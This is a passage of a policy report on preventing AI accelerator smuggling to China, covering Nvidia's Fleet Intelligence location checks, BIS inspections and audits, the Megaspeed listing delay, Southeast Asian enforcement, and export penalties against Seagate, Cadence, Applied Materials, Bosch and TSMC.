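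Nobody in these trials was trying to hide a chip, so they show how precise the method is with an honest owner but are weaker evidence of how it would work with a dishonest one. They also timed the connection to the computer rather than a signed reply from the accelerator. To tie the result to a particular accelerator, Alpay and Alpay recorded a pattern of tiny timing differences inside it. This distinguished the two chips they compared, but those were different products, which are easier to tell apart than two B200s from the same batch. Researchers have separately built a rudimentary version of the signed test for the H100.

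Published figures for location accuracy vary. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that argues for mandatory checks, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Both are too imprecise to reliably distinguish central Singapore from Johor Bahru, but precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which matters far more for smuggling.

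The cost of location verification isn't a serious obstacle for Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure would buy 500 servers at $25,000 each and is about 0.006% of Nvidia's revenue in its last full financial year.

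### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's own tool started as a maintenance product. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" to help data centre operators keep their accelerators running, and invited customers to try an early version called NVIDIA GPU Health. In May 2026, it made the service generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence.

The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent collects readings of power use, temperature, workload, memory, network links and errors, along with the machine's software versions, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change any settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

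Every day, or on request, the service also checks that each accelerator is genuine. The accelerator signs measurements of its own firmware with a built-in certificate, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values. This would expose a dummy server, which couldn't produce a valid signature. But the check works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, Fleet Intelligence collects readings without the signed proof. It doesn't support the A100. Most of the chips that prosecutors have specified are A100s, H100s and H200s, so the tool's strongest check would not have covered them. This limit may be partly Nvidia's choice, since there is a working prototype for the H100, although Nvidia says that Blackwell chips have better security features for the purpose.

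It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes a location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes no such estimate. It instructs customers to sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and a newly enrolled machine appears as "unassigned" until someone assigns it to one. A smuggler could assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called Johor. Nvidia would notice the false location if it compares the zones with measured delays, but it has not published its method or error rate.

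Nvidia also hasn't said who reviews the results. It says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS. This helps an honest neocloud prove where its chips are, but catching a dishonest one requires someone at Nvidia or BIS to notice that machines have moved or stopped reporting. Unread data on Nvidia's servers could also create a legal problem for the company, because BIS could argue that it had the facts and consciously disregarded them.

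### Who has to install it

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. Bloomberg called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The announcement leaves unclear whether existing customers are bound. It gives no start date, list of covered chips, or penalty for neoclouds that refuse. Voltgrid News interprets the requirement as a condition of buying, so it would apply to new orders. That version is the easiest to enforce because Nvidia can withhold chips it hasn't delivered. Nvidia probably can't compel a company to install software on servers the company already owns unless the original contract provided for it. But it could get much the same result by refusing to sell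 to any neocloud that hasn't also enrolled its older machines. A company that has finished buying or already has something to hide would have little reason to comply.

Fleet Intelligence covered "over 100,000" data centre accelerators at the time of the announcement. Nvidia has not published the total number in use, but its computing revenue in the year to January 2026 was roughly $160 billion, which would be about 5.3 million accelerators at $30,000 each. By this rough estimate, the tool covered around 2% of one year's sales, and a smaller share of everything Nvidia has sold. It covered fewer accelerators than Nvidia runs in its own cloud service, and fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

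The new requirement should raise that number a lot, but it applies only to cloud companies. Megaspeed would have had to enrol, and Aperia probably would have too if it had presented itself as a cloud company. Hao Global claimed to be buying for a user in the United States and then for an AI company in Thailand, so the requirement might not have applied to either order. Flying Tiger, a server dealer, might also have been exempt. A smuggler could avoid the requirement by claiming to be a university or a manufacturer, unless Nvidia extends it to every large buyer abroad.

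Many neoclouds also buy from server makers. Nvidia would have to make those companies pass the enrollment requirement on to their customers and report which serial numbers each customer received. Without that list, Nvidia can't identify the machines that should be enrolled but aren't.

### Visiting the data centre

Nvidia says it will continue its "post-shipment verifications" at customers' sites, where an inspector compares the accelerators in the building with a list of those the customer received. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly. They propose that the inspector get the serial numbers and a plan of the racks in advance, test a random sample of machines, check the labels for tampering and verify who the hosts are.

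A visit can reveal things that software can't, such as machines the owner never connected, an empty hall or too little electricity. But it covers a single day, so a smuggler can rent space for it, as the broker in Grunewald and Fist's 2024 case did. Nvidia also needs the customer's permission to enter and, as at Megaspeed, to look inside the boxes. Nvidia could include a right of access to every rack in its contracts and require server makers to include the same right in theirs.

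Cheaper substitutes include video inspections, in which an employee walks through the data centre with a camera while the inspector gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These instructions make it harder to pass off a recording or an AI-generated video as live footage. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the owner to send in a few accelerators, chosen at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. They want BIS to run this through American embassies, but a chipmaker could run its own version through a local service centre. A chip diverted to Shenzhen would be hard to get back to Kuala Lumpur in time. As with the dummy servers, a few dozen random requests would very probably expose a customer that was missing a tenth of its chips.

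Avellar and Grunewald recommend measuring delays continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong, which makes sense given the costs. If 200 of a neocloud's 1,000 accelerators stopped reporting in one week, ordinary failures could not explain it, and an inspector could be there within days.

### Chips that never report

The largest gap is between the factory and the data centre, because network checks begin only when somebody installs and connects an accelerator. Hardware diverted before then, as Hao Global's was and Company-1's allegedly was, never reports a location.

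Nvidia could set a deadline for buyers to enroll their accelerators. If 1,000 accelerators shipped to Johor in March and none had enrolled by June, Nvidia would have a reason to ask where they were. A missed deadline wouldn't prove smuggling, since the accelerators might still be in their crates, but an honest buyer could show those crates to an inspector.

The deadline would be more effective if the next delivery depended on meeting it. Flying Tiger's first batch was only two servers. If Nvidia and Super Micro had required those two to report from Chief Telecom's building before releasing any more, at most two could have been diverted, instead of the 74 that allegedly reached China. The best argument for tracking as a means of prevention is that it can limit the loss to the first batch. A patient smuggler could use that batch legitimately and divert a later one, but this would take money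 and time.

Some legitimate data centres are deliberately cut off from the internet, for example to protect secret work. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks in *The Chip Security Act*, accepts periodic visits as the alternative for such sites. A smuggler could also claim to need an isolated network, so the chipmaker would have to visit these customers more often than others.

Even perfect location data would not identify who is using an accelerator. An accelerator in Johor gives the same heat and workload readings whether a bank in Jakarta or a laboratory in Hangzhou is renting it.

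Finally, neither software nor visits can recover a chip. The agent only reads data, and Nvidia says its accelerators have no remote off switch, a feature that is the subject of a separate political dispute. Once a server is in Shenzhen, its new owner can delete the agent. Nvidia then has only a serial number, a last known location, and the name of a customer it should stop supplying.

### Security and customers' trust

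Nvidia's main objection to tracking has been that customers must be able to trust its chips. CAIS Action Fund quotes its slogan as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and if Nvidia built one for the American government, criminals or foreign spies might find it too. Customers abroad might also fear that Washington would one day switch off their data centres. Nvidia has reason to take this seriously, because in summer 2025 China's internet regulator summoned it over claims that its chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

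This is a strong argument against remote shutdown but a much weaker one against measuring the delay in a chip's reply, which requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The chip signs a random number and returns it, without revealing the data it is processing or its exact position. Customers can read the agent's source code to see what it sends.

Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check needs. Nvidia can see how busy each customer's machines are, and the service keeps the readings for a year by default, though customers can change that. A cloud company might reasonably not want a supplier to know how much spare capacity it has when the two next negotiate, and a foreign government might not want data about its national computing centre stored on an American company's servers. Nvidia could address much of this concern by offering a separate software agent that only confirms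 identity and location.

Few honest customers are likely to switch to Chinese chips over a location check while Nvidia's accelerators are scarce, which weakens the commercial objection to such checks. Transformer reports that Huawei, the obvious alternative, is still far behind in quality and volume. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, worried that the new American rules were "vilifying an entire region". But *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would promise to implement the tool "by all means" if it helped his customers get approval for chips.

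Nvidia has now judged the risk to customers' trust acceptable, at least for foreign neoclouds. Huang told senators that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia would struggle to argue again that location checks are impossible or necessarily make its products unsafe. It can still fairly argue that checks should be limited to location, and that it can't be expected to find a machine whose owner has unplugged it.

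## What distributors and governments can check

A server maker normally arranges delivery, so it knows where a server first goes without tracking software. It also knows who paid. Governments know less about ordinary sales, but they can demand bank records, open crates and arrest people.

### What sellers learn from a sale

A large order involves weeks of contact between seller and buyer, during which the seller has to ask about power, cooling and network cabling. A buyer with no interest in those questions may not intend to switch the servers on. If the seller's technicians install the machines, they see the building and can record the serial numbers in each rack. In the Houston case, a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre, so Lenovo never had to see where they would run. A seller can avoid this by delivering large orders only to the building where the buyer will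 use them.

Sellers usually make their buyers promise to obey US export law. If a buyer breaks the promise, the seller can sue for damages, but a shell company has no assets to pay them. Terms such as a right to inspect the site or to deliver in stages are more useful because they let the seller act before it loses the hardware. Nvidia's rules for B300 servers in Taiwan required an inspection, but the requirement failed when a manager allegedly vouched for a visit that never took place.

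Server makers earn much less on each sale than Nvidia does. Super Micro's gross profit was about 11% of its sales in the financial year that ended in June 2025, while Nvidia's was about 75% in the year that ended that January. Large distributors typically keep around 7%. On a $250,000 server, an 11% margin leaves $27,500 before salaries and other overheads. If a visit to the buyer costs $5,000, its share of the gross profit is:

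2 servers: $5,000 ÷ $55,000 ≈ 9%

200 servers: $5,000 ÷ $5,500,000 ≈ 0.1%

Thin margins therefore explain why a seller would skip visits to small buyers, but they are a poor excuse for not checking Hao Global's $55.6 million order. They also make large orders harder to refuse, because a low-margin seller needs volume to cover its fixed costs and may have borrowed to buy hardware that loses value if the sale falls through. Nvidia loses less by refusing a doubtful order, since other buyers are waiting for the chips. That is a good reason for Nvidia to help pay for inspections that its server makers carry out.

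The smallest resellers may have no compliance staff, and the owner who approves a sale also keeps the profit. Competing sellers don't normally tell each other which buyers they have refused, partly because they fear being sued, so a refused buyer can try again elsewhere, as the group in the Thai case allegedly did. Nvidia or BIS could collect those refusals and warn other sellers.

### How many inspections BIS can make

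In an end-use check, an official visits the foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. This averages about 25 per country across all the kinds of products BIS controls. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. The other 1,786 came after shipment, when an inspector can discover that a server is missing but can't prevent the loss.

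BIS officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and BIS wanted 30. By July 2026, there were 25, and BIS was asking for 65, according to the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. If each officer keeps up the 2025 pace:

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks per officer a year

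25 officers × 135 ≈ 3,400 checks

65 officers × 135 ≈ 8,800 checks

These figures are generous because counting thousands of servers takes longer than finding one machine tool. Even so, 25 officers could visit every foreign buyer known to have accumulated thousands of accelerators if BIS gave those visits priority, though they could not follow up every reseller's order for a dozen servers.

BIS's enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The request for the whole bureau is $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Congress may not grant all of it, since the administration asked for $303 million for 2026 and got $235 million. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement staff had "more cases and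 leads than they can handle".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement unit as a whole did bring in more than it cost in fiscal 2025, collecting about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution on a budget of $87 million, according to figures from its head, David Peters, in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. But a single $95 million settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, made up nearly 90% of that year's civil penalties. Revenue is a poor measure of the value of extra inspectors in Malaysia, for example, because they might prevent a lot of smuggling without producing a fine of that size.

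### What the auditors found

More inspectors will help only if BIS sends them to the right places and acts on what they find. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed inspections in China and Hong Kong. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks over five years against 9.3 million exports, or one check for every 14,600.

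That ratio sounds worse than it is. In its reply to an earlier audit, BIS pointed out that it has no jurisdiction over most American exports, and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. A better denominator would be the number of high-risk shipments, which the audit doesn't give.

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS did select were still open in the computer system. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, covering goods worth $1.75 million, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, staff failed to put the Chinese parties from 13 unsatisfactory checks on an internal watch list, so later licence applications might not have received extra scrutiny. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau accepted both recommendations and added the missing names or opened investigative leads.

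The earlier audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, but its findings on how BIS chooses its targets apply to chips too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) reports that eight specialists searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist went back one year in the records, while another went back five.

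BIS replied that almost 20% of these checks had unsatisfactory results, which it took as evidence that the checks worked. But inspectors found signs of a violation in only 38 of the 676 checks, or about 6%. They couldn't complete another 94, for example because they couldn't find the buyer or the buyer wouldn't cooperate. An incomplete check is a useful warning about a buyer only if somebody records it, and BIS never put 15 of those 94 buyers on its watch list.

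The auditors also wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to inspect. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to rush. That objection is fair if the number becomes a quota, but without some estimate, Congress can't tell whether 65 officers would be enough. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that BIS also had no long-term workforce plan, although BIS's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

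The buyer also often knows the inspectors are coming. BIS schedules visits with foreign governments or the companies, since American officers have no police powers abroad. Prosecutors say the men in the Super Micro case were swapping serial-number stickers the day before an inspection. Besides testing machines at random, an officer could ask for the site's electricity bills. Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1. At up to 10 kilowatts each, those servers could draw about 21 megawatts when busy, while a warehouse of dummy servers would use hardly any power.

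### Subpoenas, seizures and hidden trackers

When a buyer lies convincingly, a seller can refuse the order, but unlike investigators, it can't make the buyer's bank reveal where the money came from. In the Houston case, bank records connected Hao Global's deposit to a Hong Kong logistics company. Governments can also use intercepted messages and informants, and hold a shipment while they check its paperwork.

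BIS reported 705 detentions, 232 seizures and 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025. Readers can learn little about accelerators from these totals, because the defendants on BIS's list for that year include people who sent guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and stolen cars abroad.

American customs data doesn't cover servers shipped from factories in Asia. Even for American exports, BIS specialists ask the exporter for the invoice, purchase order and technical description before an inspection. To inspect servers assembled in Asia, BIS needs the server maker to tell it which serial numbers went to which building.

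Investigators can follow a shipment without the buyer's knowledge. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge said agents used them only for selected shipments under investigation, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025) reports that the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, and that the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. American Bazaar reported that the sources thought BIS was probably responsible, perhaps with Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI.

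Unlike Fleet Intelligence, these trackers can work in transit, before anyone installs the server. A tracker in the packaging no longer works if smugglers repack the goods, as a logistics firm allegedly did for Company-1. A tracker inside the server stays with it through repacking, but someone who opens the case can find it.

Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) notes that American police have used location trackers for decades, but their use in chip shipments is relatively new. Tracking suits a criminal case better than routine prevention. Agents who let a tracked shipment continue may find the warehouse and the final buyer but risk losing the chips, while stopping it early saves the hardware but warns the suspects. A company could put openly declared trackers on its crates, which would at least deter careless smugglers, but it could not raid the warehouse where the crates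 ended up.

### The delay over Megaspeed

The government's handling of Megaspeed shows that having these powers doesn't guarantee quick action. Commerce began its inquiry in 2024. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company together and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection.

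The delay mattered because an Entity List entry, unlike Nvidia's own block, applies to every seller. BIS listed Megaspeed with six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and will refuse licences for them by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any occurred, so Commerce did not need to prove smuggling before it acted.

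Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the wait. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he told CNBC "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favoured a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen". (War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the US Trade Representative.) The decision belongs to a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, which can add a company by majority vote under the EAR. If Bessent is right, the other departments may have had the votes to overrule Commerce, so they should say whether they ever forced a vote. But Commerce still has plenty of room to delay, because it chairs the committee and BIS publishes the rule.

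BIS may have had a good reason to wait. A public listing can prompt a suspect to move hardware and destroy records, and the Justice Department had a criminal investigation to protect. BIS could have reduced that risk by sending confidential "is informed" letters to Nvidia and the main server makers. No such letter about Megaspeed has become public.

Some people in the administration had come to believe Lutnick was holding up action against Megaspeed, according to an Axios report cited in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). Axios also reported that a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had reached Lutnick. If it did, Commerce had intelligence that Nvidia's compliance staff could not have collected. The memo's date would show how long Lutnick had to act on it.

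Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the Banking Committee, said there was "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the chip controls. Hanson (2026), in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*, notes that Kennedy has presented no specific evidence that the department knowingly let chips reach China. Public Citizen, a campaign group, is less cautious, titling its account *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. The dates of the inspection and the listing support the charge that Commerce was slow, but they do not establish why, and "mishandled" would be unfair if prosecutors had asked it to wait.

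Commerce says it followed the rules, but it did not immediately answer Axios's questions about Bessent's remarks. In his July testimony, Kessler had defended the department's wider record by citing a rise in BIS penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. That increase doesn't explain the delay over one company.

Lutnick has yet to give his account to the Senate. His spokesperson said in mid-November that he would testify voluntarily, and the committee chairman, Tim Scott, had asked him to appear on 10 December. Kennedy said on 1 December that Lutnick was no longer willing. After negotiations involving the White House, Lutnick committed to 17 December. On 3 December, the committee authorised Scott to issue a subpoena if he doesn't appear. Scott has also ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, Gioino reports.

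Senators may also ask about Nvidia's influence on the rules. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, says Nvidia's general counsel testified that Commerce had given him direct access to shape export rules before it issued them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Regulators need a chipmaker's technical advice, but if Kim's account is accurate, companies that the rules were meant to restrict had time to prepare for them.

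### Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan

American officers abroad depend on the host country to stop a shipment or search a building. Until recently, reexporting a server from Malaysia to China could break American law without breaking any Malaysian export rule. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused.

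Malaysia's permit rule gave its customs officers their own grounds for seizing servers, and the 30-day notice period gives officials time to check a declared buyer. The rule does little to stop a smuggler who declares the servers as ordinary computer parts. To catch that, customs officers would need to compare what leaves the ports with what data centres imported, or with Chinese import figures. The rule also doesn't require a permit for a server that stays in Johor while a Chinese company rents it.

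Singapore's export controls mostly follow lists that many countries have agreed on. Its ministers said in 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce another government's unilateral rules, though it would not tolerate deception. This position helps explain why its prosecutors charged the Aperia executives with fraud. The ministers also said that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, so customs inspections there would miss most of what Singaporean companies buy. Singapore is better placed to check the companies themselves, because it has their registration papers and can demand their bank records.

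Thailand's main law on sensitive exports, from 2019, targets goods related to weapons of mass destruction, so prosecutors may struggle to apply it to a server bound for a commercial AI company. But Thailand's electricity companies are state-owned, and their records could have helped officials check whether OBON, the Bangkok firm that Bloomberg identified as Company-1, was running the servers it had bought.

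Taiwan has the best chance of stopping a diversion early, because many servers leave from its factories. It has security reasons of its own to keep advanced chips from China, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC on its list of restricted buyers. Its authorities seized 56 of the B300 servers in the Keelung case. An American officer in Taiwan could pass on warnings about suspicious buyers before the servers leave, and Gerut reports that Congress has provided for hiring one.

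All four governments want to keep the business accelerators bring. Malaysia and Thailand are courting data centre investors, Singapore earns money as a trading hub, and Taiwan's manufacturers build the servers. They have little to gain from becoming known as smuggling routes, particularly now that BIS requires licences for most sales to three of the four. BIS reports that recent trade agreements also oblige several countries to align with American controls and cooperate on enforcement.

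### Which checks need company data

| Check | Who can make it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Can the site power the servers? | Server maker, chipmaker or host government | The buyer's permission, or the utility's records |
| Is one buyer ordering from several sellers? | Chipmaker or BIS | Order lists from every server maker |
| Where did the buyer's money come from? | Investigators with power to demand bank records | The payment details from the seller |
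| Does a crate contain what its papers declare? | Customs | A tip, or serial numbers that identify the shipment |
| Where does a suspect shipment go after delivery? | Investigators with hidden trackers | Usually the seller's help, before the goods leave |
| Who is renting the accelerators? | Cloud company | The tenants' ownership records |

Only governments can compel a bank to disclose information, seize a shipment or bar every seller from supplying a suspect. To choose their targets well, they need order lists and serial numbers, which the chipmaker and server makers hold. Companies also have to do most of the checking before delivery, because BIS did only 54 pre-licence checks in a year. The November rule should allow BIS to do more of these checks in Southeast Asia, because BIS can now delay a sale there until someone has visited the buyer.

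Chipmakers and BIS have to share information with each other. For example, Nvidia might report that a buyer has placed matching orders with three server makers, and BIS might already know from intelligence that the buyer is a front. BIS need not reveal its source, because an "is informed" letter is enough for Nvidia to hold back the chips.

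## How other manufacturers have been held responsible for diversion

The US government has punished several technology manufacturers whose products reached restricted Chinese buyers. In its biggest recent cases, though, the manufacturer or its subsidiary sold to the restricted buyer directly. Nvidia's chips usually pass through a server maker, and perhaps a reseller, before they reach a smuggler. Nvidia's position is therefore more like that of TSMC, whose chips ended up inside Huawei's processors, or of the tobacco companies whose cigarettes smugglers brought into Europe.

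### Four penalties for a company's own sales

| Manufacturer | Restricted buyer | Who made the sale | Value | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Huawei | Seagate | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence (2025) | A military university using an alias | Cadence's Chinese subsidiary | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | SMIC | Applied Materials, through its Korean subsidiary | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
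| Bosch (2026) | Huawei | Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

Seagate knew its hard drives were going to Huawei. In August 2020, BIS began requiring a licence to sell Huawei certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The only two other hard drive makers stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate announced in September that it would continue. According to BIS (2023), Seagate admitted supplying Huawei with about 7.4 million drives on 429 occasions by September 2021 and extending it more than $1 billion in credit.

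BIS estimated that the $300 million penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. A fine of exactly twice the profit deters only companies that expect at least a 50% chance of being caught. BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, so Seagate kept its export privileges. A suspended order may be the most credible threat against a large chipmaker, since BIS can use it without shutting the company down.

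Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, is the best example of a manufacturer that had the facts but did not act on them. Its Chinese subsidiary sold or lent $45.3 million worth of products to "Central South CAD Center", an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since February 2015. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes the clues. The customer's address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus. Sales staff wrote to the customer at university email addresses. Engineers supervised an installation at the university, and one technician called the site a "military based campus".

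Finance staff elsewhere in Cadence also had clues. In April 2020, a credit manager noted that Cadence had reviewed the customer's credit since 2011 without obtaining financial information, and that there was "literally nothing" about the customer in English. Cadence relied on the customer's payment history instead and exported another $15.6 million of products. That September, a rule change led Cadence's American lawyers to examine customers more closely. They found the warning signs and stopped the sales.

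Cadence then transferred the university's software and chip designs to Phytium, which one employee called "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer under General Prohibition Ten because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were unlawful. The charge is a useful precedent for what a chipmaker may do after it discovers a diversion. It is not a useful precedent for a chipmaker whose only act was an earlier sale to a server maker, because Cadence itself made both the original exports and the later transfer.

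BIS also charged Cadence over three customers, including Huawei and SMIC, that Cadence had cut off when they joined the Entity List. Gaps in Cadence's systems had let them keep downloading software, although most of it was useless without licence keys, which Cadence withheld. These charges did not depend on what Cadence knew. Nvidia's block on Megaspeed reportedly left a wider gap because other sellers kept supplying Megaspeed, but Nvidia did not make those exports itself.

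Half of Cadence's $95.3 million penalty would count as paid once the company paid its criminal penalty. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million in all, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Prosecutors said the company and its employees knew about the alias, a stronger accusation than BIS's "reason to know".

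BIS warned Applied Materials about supplying SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, but nobody has shown that Nvidia received such a warning about Megaspeed. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an "is informed" letter saying that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain equipment. The company was already planning to finish some of its ion implanters, which are used to make chips, in South Korea instead of Massachusetts. The day after the letter, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, and Applied Materials then made 54 unlicensed shipments to it through its Korean subsidiary. BIS's charges also covered two attempted shipments, one of them before the listing.

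According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Applied Materials believed that the work in Korea had made the machines foreign products. BIS rejected that argument. Nearly all the parts came from the United States or had passed through it, and the company had applied for licences to send the same kind of equipment directly to SMIC. BIS (2026) announced a penalty of twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, but only about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion. The settlement also requires audits, and the executives responsible have left the company.

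Bosch paid much less in proportion to its sales. Morales (2026) reports in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* that the company sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. Bosch cooperated with the government and became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The difference gives a chipmaker a good reason to cooperate if it finds unlawful sales in its own records.

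BIS does not mention Nvidia in its accounts of the Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials cases, so any lesson for AI accelerators is an inference. BIS could hold the sellers responsible because their own files identified the customer and the shipments. Cadence's files also contained the evidence that the customer's name was false. Nvidia would have comparable records for Chinese customers it supplies under licence, and perhaps for Megaspeed. If Nvidia sold chips directly to Megaspeed and its staff had seen evidence of a Chinese parent, the Cadence case would be a close match. Nvidia has much less evidence about Hao Global, which bought from Lenovo and lied about the end user.

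BIS also held Cadence responsible for what its foreign sales staff knew, even though the company's lawyers in the United States discovered those facts only years later. Cadence settled, so no court decided how far that responsibility extends.

### TSMC's chips inside Huawei's processors

TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and the same chips turned up in AI processors sold by Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B in autumn 2024 and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C.

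John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS about the case on 6 August 2026. He cited an estimate that TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and said that Huawei obtained millions of dies through Sophgo (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Sophgo has denied any direct business link with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

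TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. The Commerce Department investigated, and TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion if the $500 million estimate is right. Moolenaar's letter, 16 months later, still described the penalty as potential.

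To penalise TSMC under the special controls on Huawei, BIS would need to show that TSMC knew Huawei was involved. Seagate could not have denied knowing of Huawei's involvement in its own case, but TSMC can say that Sophgo deceived it. If the dies were powerful enough to need a licence for any Chinese buyer, as Moolenaar implies by calling them "controlled", BIS could argue that Sophgo's deception about Huawei makes no difference.

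TSMC also had evidence that a server maker never has, because a foundry receives the customer's design. Tom's Hardware reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had itself made for Huawei. Comparing the two designs might have exposed the front company without any inquiry into its owners. Nvidia can't check buyers this way, because the H200 is the same whoever orders it.

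The teardown gave unusually clear proof of who had made the product. It also led straight to Sophgo, because TSMC had made that design for only one customer. An investigator who opened a server in Shenzhen could recognise an Nvidia accelerator even more easily, but Nvidia sells the same chip to many server makers, so finding out who diverted it would also require the serial number and the matching sales records.

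### Presuming that a chip is restricted

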